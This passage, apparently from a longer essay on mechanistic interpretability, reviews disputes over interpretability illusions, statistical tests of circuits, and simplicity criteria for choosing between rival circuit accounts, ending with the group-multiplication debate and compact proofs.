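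Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test would also reject the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Most of that neuron's direction is unreadable in the test's sense. When Wu and colleagues patched only the readable part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

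That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the readable part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling that part to length 1 gives the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse. Only one direction is readable in this network, so the supposedly illusory direction has the same readable part and also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which makes it look more genuine than the third neuron. So the test cannot pick out the illusion, with or without rescaling, in the example designed to illustrate it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part of the MLP's activations has 768 dimensions.

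Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the copying network are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. Wu and colleagues go further and compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two equally good ways. They regard the so-called illusions as facts about how the network represents information.

The two groups also disagree about GPT-2, though they got much the same numbers. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that 70% of swaps succeeded in the running sum and 4% in the MLP. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think the 46.7% fall in the margin matters more, because three components with that effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that the margin can fall by a large percentage when nothing of interest happens. If the probability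 of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. This objection is weaker for GPT-2, whose usual margin of about 3.5 logits makes the right name roughly 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

Two accounts of the MLP fit the measurements. It may take no part in the task, or it may contain two records of the name order whose effects cancel until patching along a single direction disturbs the balance. Patching the whole MLP cannot distinguish these accounts, because it changes both records at once. Makelov and colleagues admit that the second account is possible but consider it less likely, because near-perfect cancellation should be rare. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This seems to be their best evidence, since we can infer little about what the MLP has learned from a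 direction that exists regardless.

The groups were closer than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues thanked Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, for his criticism, and the version of their paper published in 2024 lists him as a co-author.

### How six published circuits did

A claim that certain components belong to a circuit doesn't need a learned mapping, because those components are already parts of the network. Interventions may still separate rival circuits only slightly. In one toy network, two subcircuits matched the whole network equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. When the components they shared with the network were set to other values from their normal range, one subcircuit matched the network slightly more closely. Extreme values were less useful, because almost every subcircuit passed when shared components were set to them, probably because the neurons'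 response flattens out there, and both subcircuits failed when components outside them were set to extreme values.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits in larger models. Three of them are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
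- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two are the known circuits of transformers compiled from programs, like the one Miller and colleagues studied. The other four handle indirect objects, repeated sequences (induction), date ranges (greater-than) and Python function documentation (docstring).

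| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss violations.

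The indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 both failed every test, but they were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either much less faithful.

Shi and colleagues found that removing any of the four circuits that researchers had found by hand did more damage than removing the same number of connections from outside the circuit. Yet removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing every connection in the model when they substituted values from an altered prompt, but not when they substituted zero. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not a sufficient measure of its quality.

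These results are more useful for identifying weak circuits than for choosing between strong ones. Random circuits are easy to beat, and an indirect object circuit that beats them could still tie with one of the alternatives that Chen and colleagues found by searching. Minimality can also favour the wrong circuit when a network has redundancy. In the two-pathway network, removing A from {A, B} leaves the output unchanged, so A looks unnecessary, although {A, B} is the only circuit that gives the right answer under every intervention.

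### Do ties last?

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that empirical equivalence is relative to a state of science, which implies that ties may be temporary. Two theories that make the same predictions now may make different ones once scientists have new instruments or auxiliary assumptions, and nobody can rule this out in advance.

They also denied that theories with the same predictions are always equally supported by the evidence. The theory of continental drift implies both that regions of the Earth have had very different climates in the past and that the magnetism in old rocks points in unexpected directions. Measurements of the magnetism support the theory as a whole, and through it the claim about climate, although that claim by itself implies nothing about magnetism.

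André Kukla replied that even a temporary tie can cause trouble. If every theory has some equally successful rival at any given time, scientists always face underdetermination, even if the rivals change. Carl Hoefer and Alexander Rosenberg pointed out that the argument from changing auxiliaries doesn't apply to complete systems of the world, which already include every auxiliary assumption. Kukla also described ways to construct rivals, such as a theory on which the original is false but everything observable happens as if it were true. Laudan and Leplin dismissed these rivals as parasitic on real theories.

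A similar reply applies to the mappings in Sutter and colleagues' proof. A mapping that works backwards from the desired output can make any algorithm fit, so a researcher can reasonably refuse to treat the result as a discovery about the network. This reply doesn't rule out the rival circuits in GPT-2 or the alternative readings of the XOR networks, because those came from ordinary searches with ordinary standards of success.

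Full access to a network supports Laudan and Leplin's argument in one respect. Physicists may wait decades for an instrument that can separate two theories, but an interpretability researcher can immediately read every activation and set it to any value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet because one is magnetised. Explanations that tie on outputs alone can often be separated by a similar test, as {A} and {B} were. The same paper cautions that a successful intervention shows an effect under the conditions tested, and does not establish that the component is the mechanism for the behaviour.

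Researchers with access to a network's internals still haven't run every possible experiment on them. GPT-2 small has roughly 528 million pairs of connections that a researcher could cut, and the choice of larger groups, replacement values and prompts adds many more experiments. Some ties between rival explanations may look permanent only because nobody has tried the combination that would break them.

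In other respects, full access weakens Laudan and Leplin's case. They expected changes in auxiliary assumptions to break ties, but such changes can also create them. In Sutter and colleagues' first task, the layers differed under linear mappings but looked alike under non-linear ones. Laudan and Leplin's argument also relies on observations that scientists cannot yet make, and few of those remain for a network. In the XOR networks, for example, Méloux and colleagues could already read every neuron's activation on every input. A better instrument will not show where the cut between 0 and 1 belongs. The indirect evidence that Laudan and Leplin described, perhaps from how similar networks behave, might still favour one reading.

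## What would make a simplicity criterion principled?

An obvious way to choose between several readings of the same XOR circuit is to take the simplest. Interpretability researchers already prefer small circuits to large ones, mostly because small circuits are easier to understand. Quine regarded such preferences as pragmatic, and a pragmatic preference is no reason to believe the chosen account. A principled criterion would give a reason to believe the simpler account, or at least to expect better predictions from it. It would also define "simple" in a way that people can apply without knowing which account they want to win.

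### Counting parts

The usual measure is the number of parts in a circuit, and "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimal circuit with a toy network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v1 copies x2;
- v2 and v3 both copy x1;
- v4 and v5 both compute x1 XOR x2;
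- v6 computes x2 XOR x2, which is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The nodes v2 and v3 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, which leaves x2 as the output. Any subset of the nodes is a possible circuit, and it counts as faithful if the XOR of its nodes also equals x2 on every input. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful.

| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example | Circuits of this grade |
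|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v1 | 1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 is only locally minimal because v1 still works alone if v2 and v3 are removed together. Hadad and colleagues give the circuit of v1 to v5 as an example of the weakest grade, but it is also locally minimal.

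Weaker grades of minimality take fewer tests to reach. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, whereas the proposed method for locally minimal circuits may need a number that grows with the square of that size. Searches that use less compute can also miss much smaller circuits. Suppose a search starts from the whole toy network and removes one node at a time, much as ACDC does with edges. It drops v6 and then stops. Removing any of the other five nodes breaks the circuit, so the search never finds the circuit that consists of v1 alone.

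Only the strictest grade picks out a single circuit here, and in other networks even that grade sometimes leaves a tie. In the two-pathway network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, {A} and {B} tie with one node each. The smallest circuit may also describe the network badly. If a researcher sets v2 to 0 in the full toy network, the output changes from x2 to x1 XOR x2. The circuit {v1} omits v2, so it implies that the output won't change.

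The count also depends on what someone treats as a part. A circuit with fewer heads than its rival may well have more edges.

### Charging for exceptions

Counting parts ignores both an account's mistakes and its claims about what the parts compute. Description length puts all of these into one unit, the bit. The minimum description length principle recommends the account M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

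where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the account and L(D | M) is the number needed to recover the data D once the account is known.

Suppose an account predicts a network's yes-or-no answers on 1,024 inputs and gets 24 of them wrong. The account and a list of its exceptions are enough to recover all the answers, because reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right. There are about 2^161 ways to choose 24 inputs from 1,024, so identifying the exceptions takes about 161 bits. Stating how many there are takes another 10, for a total of 171. A rival without exceptions therefore gives a shorter total description only if its extra machinery takes less than 171 bits to describe, or less than 161 if it also needs 10 bits to state that it has no exceptions. Naming one of GPT-2 small's 32,500 edges takes about 15 bits, so 171 bits would be enough to name 11 extra edges but not to describe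 what they do.

A pattern in the exceptions changes the result. If all 24 are sentences in which the subject comes first, a short clause can replace the list and may take far fewer than 171 bits. Measuring simplicity by description length therefore favours explaining exceptions over listing them.

The number of tests also matters. With 240 exceptions among 10,240 inputs, the error rate is the same, but specifying the exceptions takes about 1,650 bits, while describing the rival's machinery takes no more than before. Interpretability researchers can often generate as many prompts as they like, so they could make a fixed error rate outweigh any fixed amount of machinery by adding prompts. The size of the test set is therefore part of the criterion.

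### Simple in which language?

Bits and gates both presuppose a language. XOR has two familiar formulas, "at least one and not both" and "one without the other". Their lengths depend on the gates available:

| Formula | With AND, OR and NOT | With OR, NOT and a single "a and not b" gate |
|---|---|---|
| (a or b) and not (a and b) | 4 gates | 4 gates |
| (a and not b) or (b and not a) | 5 gates | 3 gates |

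The second set of gates has no AND, so "a and b" becomes "a and not (not b)", which takes two gates. Both sets can express the same formulas, but they rank "a and b" and "a and not b" in opposite orders of simplicity. The network's neurons don't settle which set to use either. A common kind of artificial neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a single one can compute either formula equally well.

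Sterkenburg (2023) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex.

Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a principled simplicity criterion. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some general-purpose programming language. According to the invariance theorem, an object's complexities in any two such languages differ by at most a constant c, which is the same for every object. This is because a program in either language can be turned into an equivalent program in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program.

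The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can matter for circuit accounts because they are short. Picking out the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit from GPT-2 small's 144 takes about 95 bits, whereas an interpreter usually takes hundreds or thousands. Suppose c is 1,000 bits, and one account takes 500 bits and its rival 600. In the other language, the first might take 1,500 bits and the second only a few. The theorem guarantees that both languages rank the accounts in the same order only when the gap exceeds 2c, here 2,000 bits. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers have to choose a substitute, and with it a language.

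Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about language in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But suppose "bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

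Circuit accounts can contain words like "grue". "Head 9.9 copies names" and "head 9.9 copies names in prompts of up to 500 tokens and suppresses them in longer ones" fit every indirect object test equally well, because the test sentences are short. Someone could invent a single verb for the longer description, making it as short as the first. A researcher can refute this account with a prompt of more than 500 tokens, but others like it will fit any finite set of tests. Goodman's solution was to trust the words that people have used successfully in past predictions, which he called entrenched.

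### Measures built for neural networks

Circuits made of heads and edges divide a network where its designers did. Parameter decomposition drops this restriction. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, which may each spread over several layers, and looks for components such that only a few are needed on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derive a cost for this from the description length principle. For each input, it is the sum over the active components of

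α × rank + log₂ C

C is the total number of components, and log₂ C is the number of bits needed to specify which one is active. The rank of a component is roughly the number of independent directions it reads and writes, added up over all the weight matrices. α is the number of bits counted for each unit of rank.

The choice of α determines how finely the method divides a network. Take two rank-one components that are used equally often. Kept separate, each costs α + log₂ C whenever it is used. Merged, they cost 2α + log₂ C whenever at least one is used. A little algebra shows that merging is cheaper if the share of one component's uses in which the other is also active exceeds

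2α / (2α + log₂ C)

With 1,024 components, this threshold is 50% if α is 5 and 90% if α is 45. If α is zero, all the components merge into one, which is the whole network. Braun and colleagues treat α as an adjustable setting for the resolution of the decomposition. The criterion can therefore rank decompositions at a given resolution, but it can't determine how many mechanisms a network has.

The formula also counts the information needed to point to a component but not the information needed to write out its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe an extreme way to exploit a preference for few active components. One could invent a component for each training input, chosen so that it alone produces the right output on that input. Every input would then need only one component, but together the components would form a lookup table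 that has nothing to do with how the network works. To exclude such cases, they require that ablating any combination of the unused components leaves the output unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues divided the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and each position in a text needed 205 on average. Limiting the rank was not enough to make the pieces simple, because separate mechanisms that are never active together can add up to a single rank-one piece. Some pieces did seem to take part in two unrelated computations. They therefore added a penalty that favours splitting a frequently used piece into several that are each used less often. They are not confident that this is the best choice, and they write that the field still lacks a principled, general-purpose measure of computational simplicity. One difficulty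 is that a short description of the weights used on an input need not be a short description of the computation those weights perform.

They also had to decide how to count when they compared their method with transcoders, which replace a network's MLPs with simpler approximations. The parts of the two decompositions do not correspond, so they counted active parts per module, active parts per MLP and total active parameters. Their method did better on all three measures. It no longer had a clear lead when they trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives, which suggests that the objective mattered more than the way of counting.

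None of these measures includes the effort of understanding the parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats explanations as a special kind of compression, because a zip file also compresses data but doesn't generally help anyone understand it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort of understanding separately. Its "compositional description length" is the sum of representation complexity, which measures how much it takes to describe a model's components and how they are wired together, and interpretation complexity, which measures how much it takes to relate those components to concepts that people understand. By the paper's parsimony criterion, a more compact way of dividing up the model improves the explanation if and only if it reduces representation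 complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity.

That rule follows directly from adding the two quantities, but measuring them is hard. Interpretation complexity depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and abilities. To avoid measuring it, Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that gives short descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. Compression is guaranteed to improve the explanation only if the code ranks representations by how hard the reader finds them to interpret.

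They also minimise complexity subject to a limit on error, instead of minimising the sum of the two, which can change which account is chosen. If accounts must be at least 97% accurate, the one with 24 exceptions among 1,024 passes. Its exceptions then don't count against it, so it beats any rival with more machinery. If complexity and error were summed, a rival with 100 bits of extra machinery and no exceptions would beat it.

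### Reasons to trust the simpler account

In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor, the rule that favours simple hypotheses. One recommends them because simplicity is desirable in itself, and the other because they are likely to make fewer errors on new data. The first version is reason enough to prefer an explanation that people can follow, but it doesn't help decide which of two circuits a network uses. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that they know of no "serious foundation" for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. As an alternative to choosing a single hypothesis, they point to making predictions under all the plausible hypotheses that fit the evidence.

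Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argued that an appeal to simplicity stands in for assumptions about the subject matter. For example, biologists often prefer the evolutionary tree that requires the fewest changes. This is sensible if changes are rare but can mislead if they are common, so the preference rests on a claim about evolution. John Norton takes a similar view. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), he holds that background facts alone justify inductive inferences.

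For circuits, the relevant background fact would be that training tends to produce simple mechanisms. A common, related claim is that training favours simple functions. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, consider it plausible that training favours low-norm functions, which are roughly the smooth ones, but argue that this doesn't by itself explain why networks do well on new images. A preference for smooth functions works because brightness in images usually changes gradually within an object and abruptly at its edges. This fits Sober's view, since the preference succeeds only where the subject matter suits it.

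Even if the claim about training is true, it doesn't help us choose between circuit accounts that agree on every output, because those accounts attribute the same function to the network. Smoothness is also different from having few gates or edges. A network can compute a simple function in a roundabout way, and GPT-2 small seems to do so with its several Name Movers and their backups. Sober's approach would require evidence that training produces short mechanisms, with length measured in the same units the criterion uses.

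Researchers could look for that evidence in networks whose mechanisms they already know, by checking how often the simplest account that fits is correct. Braun and colleagues report that their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. On a fourth network, whose weights they had written by hand, small changes to the method's settings changed the result a lot, and they picked the approximately correct result they show from many runs. Nobody could pick the right run this way without already knowing the network's mechanism.

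### Simplicity as a means to prediction

Malcolm Forster and Sober proposed a different justification in 1994, based on prediction. A family of curves with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in a data set along with the trend, and it then predicts new data badly. The Akaike information criterion corrects for this by subtracting the number of adjustable parameters from the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data. Kevin Kelly objected that such arguments depend on noise and concern passive prediction, whereas people act on their beliefs and can thereby change the conditions under which the data arose. His objection fits circuit research well, because a trained network has little noise of the ordinary kind and a researcher who ablates a head changes those conditions.

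The number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. The curves y = sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter, but varying α lets them separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Statistical learning theory measures flexibility directly with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of hypotheses can label in every possible way. Unlike description length, it doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are written.

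Sterkenburg gives a means-ends argument for simplicity that doesn't assume the truth is simple. Suppose someone picks a class of hypotheses, tests them all on a random sample and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If the class is very flexible, some hypothesis will probably fit the sample by luck. If the class is simple, every hypothesis in it will probably have an error rate on the sample close to its true error rate. So anyone who wants this guarantee should use a class as simple as her background knowledge allows.

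For a finite class of N hypotheses, a standard formula gives the size of the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis has an error rate on m random cases that differs from its true error rate by more than

√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Suppose a researcher tests circuits on 1,024 random prompts and wants 95% confidence. If she chose beforehand to consider 2^10 circuits, the margin of error is 7 percentage points. With 2^100 circuits, it is 19 points. If she searches all 2^32,500 subsets of GPT-2 small's edges, the margin is too wide to be useful, and she would need about 2.2 million prompts for a 7-point margin. These are worst-case figures, so fewer prompts may be enough in practice.

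The argument supports only simple classes of hypotheses, whereas a tie-breaker has to choose between individual hypotheses. Judea Pearl had already noticed in 1978 that an arbitrary class of the same size gives the same results, however complicated its members are. A thousand bizarre circuit accounts, listed in advance, would have the same guarantee as a thousand elegant ones. Short descriptions help only because there are few of them (fewer than 2^(n+1) binary strings have n bits or less). The guarantee also concerns error rates, so it can't favour either of two accounts that make the same predictions. It becomes more useful if the random cases include interventions, where rival accounts may predict different results.

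In the sequel, Sterkenburg extends the argument to a method that trades fit against simplicity. A researcher arranges classes of hypotheses in a sequence, and the method selects the hypothesis with the lowest total of sample error and a penalty for its class's flexibility. The guarantee is stronger if the best hypothesis belongs to a simple class, but some guarantee holds even if it doesn't. The reply to Norton is therefore that a preference for simplicity can be a good strategy without being a true claim about the world.

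The researcher chooses how to arrange the classes, but Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee covers only arrangements made before anyone sees the data. Without this restriction, the advice would seem empty, because the researcher could put a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly in its own class near the front of the sequence, and it would win easily. The theory doesn't determine which arrangement to choose.

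### Four tests for a criterion

A simplicity criterion should be fixed beforehand, because Sterkenburg's guarantee does not hold otherwise. This applies to every choice that can change the ranking: the gates or code, the unit that counts as a part, settings such as α, the limit on error and the number of test cases. If a researcher adopts the "a and not b" gate after finding that her preferred reading of an XOR network is "one without the other", the count of three gates is not evidence for that reading. Researchers already know the main candidates for famous cases such as the indirect object circuit, so new criteria need to be tested on behaviours that nobody has explained yet.

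A simplicity criterion should also have a justification that doesn't depend on the account it favours. Evidence about what training produces would qualify, as would a good record on networks with known mechanisms. A means-ends argument that simplicity helps us predict reliably justifies the criterion only for that purpose. The code that Gauderis and colleagues propose also has an independent justification, but that justification is a reason to expect readable explanations, and a network's mechanism may not be readable.

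A simplicity criterion should rank accounts the same way when they are described in a different language. No criterion can do this for every possible language, since someone can always invent a language to suit a particular account. A more realistic demand is that the ranking stay the same across a list of reasonable languages drawn up in advance. For the two sets of gates, the difference in length needed to guarantee this can be calculated. Each gate in either set can be built from at most two gates from the other, so translating an account at most doubles its length. An account is therefore certain to remain shorter than its rival if the rival is more than four times as long. A difference of four gates to five is far too small, so the choice between the two formulas for XOR shouldn't rest on gate counts. Some measures are unaffected by certain changes of description. For example, the rank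 of a weight matrix is the same after any rotation of the coordinates.

Finally, the criterion should count the complexity of the mapping and the auxiliary assumptions. If it ignores the mapping, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a researcher can always propose the shortest algorithm and move the complications into the mapping. At 8 bits per weight, a non-linear mapping with a million weights would add 8 million bits to the explanation, far more than any saving from using fewer gates.

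The criterion also penalises reasonable mappings for the bits needed to specify them. Naming an attention head in GPT-2 small takes about 7 bits, but specifying a single direction in the running sum takes 767 numbers, or about 6,100 bits at the same precision. If an account used such a direction to eliminate errors on 2.3% of inputs, the rate in the earlier example, it would need roughly 38,000 test cases before the bits saved by eliminating errors matched the bits needed to specify the direction. With fewer tests, the criterion would reject the direction even if the network used it.

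Kolmogorov complexity would penalise these mappings only lightly, even one with a million weights. Gradient descent finds them, so a short program containing the training procedure, a rule for generating the prompts and a random seed can reproduce them. To penalise a mapping for the weights it contains, researchers would have to agree on a code that lists those weights explicitly.

A simplicity criterion must count auxiliary assumptions too. Suppose a defender of a circuit explanation blames its 24 failures on the ablation method. If she can't say in advance which inputs the method will spoil, she still has to list them, and the list is as long as it was when she called them exceptions. Her full description gets shorter only if her assumption predicts which inputs will fail.

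| Measure | What someone has to fix first | Does the ranking survive redescription? | Does it charge for the mapping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | What counts as a part | Often not | No |
| Description length | A code and a set of test cases | If the lead is large enough | If the code includes it |
| Kolmogorov complexity | A programming language | If the lead exceeds twice the constant | Only for a program that produces it |
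| Braun and colleagues' cost | α | Under rotation, but not under a change of α | No, it leaves out what the components compute |
| Compositional description length | A code, a reader and a limit on error | Depends on the code and the reader | Yes, as interpretation complexity |

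## Does simplicity single out one circuit account?

The best evidence that simplicity can single out one account comes from a dispute about small networks that learned to multiply in a group. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The main example, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement with the same effect. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, and Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, on this task. The networks learned it almost perfectly, but the two teams disagreed about how the networks computed the answer.

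### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. Hours on a clock, for example, correspond to rotations of the dial, since turning it by three hours and then by four is the same as turning it by seven. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones, and S5 has seven irreducible representations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). For every possible answer c, it then multiplies ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹) and adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The correct c gives the highest possible total because the product is then the identity matrix.

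In the main network, the totals from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The table of weights for each input had only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, exactly the number these two representations require.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one representation whose matrices are single numbers, and proposed that the network works by elimination. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to position k, and the second moves whatever is in position m to position 5. Together they move object 1 to position 5 exactly when k = m. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one for each input, that cancel only if k = m. If they don't cancel, the network can rule out every answer that moves object 1 to position 5. A neuron outputs nothing when its sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed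 covers those cases. There are 25 checks, one for each pairing of an object with a final position, and together they leave only the right answer. The sets of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike, such as all those that move object 1 to position k, are cosets.

Across 228 networks, some trained on six objects, more than 99% of the neurons showed this grouping to some degree. Deleting the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. For example, a network that counts the cosets shared by two rearrangements would produce logits that correlate with the matrix totals. They gave particular weight to the finding that the networks improved when they replaced ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0, with the absolute value. The matrix account doesn't predict this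 improvement.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that these interventions could not settle whether a network uses cosets. They repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups of intermediate size, so a network can't be using cosets. The interventions still had similar effects to those in S5. Exchanging the two input tables reduced accuracy to 1% in S5 and to 4% in the addition networks. In both cases, reversing the sign of one table reduced accuracy to 0%, and the absolute-value intervention lowered the loss.

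Defenders of cosets could appeal to approximate cosets, which exist even where exact ones don't. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks that perform modular addition group numbers into approximate cosets, and it uses this idea to cover two different circuits for the task, known as the clock and the pizza. The idea therefore has independent support and wouldn't be ad hoc, but it makes the coset account less specific.

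### A third account and a way to score it

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. The matrices of a representation move points around in space. Wu and colleagues found that the weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only exchange with one another. For S4, the rearrangements of four objects, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For S5, the most common set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs. Given inputs x and y, the score of a possible answer z is

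−Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

The sum covers all pairs b and b′ from the set, and a is a fixed vector. If the five vectors have length 1, the dot product of any vector with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different vectors is −1/4. When z is right, ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) is the identity matrix. Pairs with b = b′ then contribute nothing, because their ReLU term is 0. Every other pair has a product of −1/4, and the minus sign makes its contribution positive. When z is wrong, the matrix maps some b′ to a different b. The product for that pair is 1, so its contribution usually becomes negative.

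The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer wins by the same margin on all 14,400 input pairs. This regularity makes a short proof possible, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had proposed judging explanations by such proofs. A researcher turns an account into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound must hold for any weights, so a false account can make it loose but not false. Researchers then judge the account by how close the bound comes to the true accuracy and by how much computation the program needs, which stands in for proof length. A program that tries every input finds the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but it needs a lot of computation.

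Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows their account exactly, and calculates how far the real network can differ from it. Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a lead of 10 logits, and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 6. Then the real network must also give the right answer. The bound is the proportion of inputs that pass this test.

| Program | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
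|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Vector account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Vector account, the 55 networks it seemed to fit | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

The vector account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Where it did not, the networks often departed visibly from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The matrix account had no program of its own, so its score is unknown. It treats how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices as a black box.

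The vector account clearly did better than the coset account, but not because it was simpler. It was more detailed, and both accounts' programs need computation that grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for trying every input. The coset account failed because it didn't constrain the weights enough. Many sets of weights cancel in the right places, and the program has to assume the worst case. Simplicity mattered in the comparison with trying every input, which would beat every explanation if computation weren't penalized.

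Compact proofs also remove one auxiliary assumption behind ordinary ablation, the choice of replacement values. Gross and colleagues describe their method as ablation with the worst possible values, so nobody can defend an account by switching from zeros to means. A defender can still blame a bad bound on the program that computes it. Wu and colleagues accept this about their own result, because turning an informal account into a program requires judgement and some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been harsher than necessary. They therefore treat a good bound as strong evidence for an account, but don't treat a bad one as strong evidence against it.

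The vector account has some independent support too. S5 has two irreducible representations with 4-by-4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest set of vectors for the common one has five members and requires 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those with a smaller minimum set. This is the kind of background fact that Sober's view of simplicity calls for, since it suggests that training favours mechanisms with fewer neurons. The pattern holds only on average, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the representations a network uses still vary with the random seed and researchers discover them only after training.

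*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU. Under an idealised form of training, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation (with its mirror image, if the two differ), and its weights take the simple rank-one form that Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem does not cover the finite sets of vectors that distinguish the third account.

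### Proofs for larger networks

The method's other early success also involved a tiny model. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees, of which these are typical:

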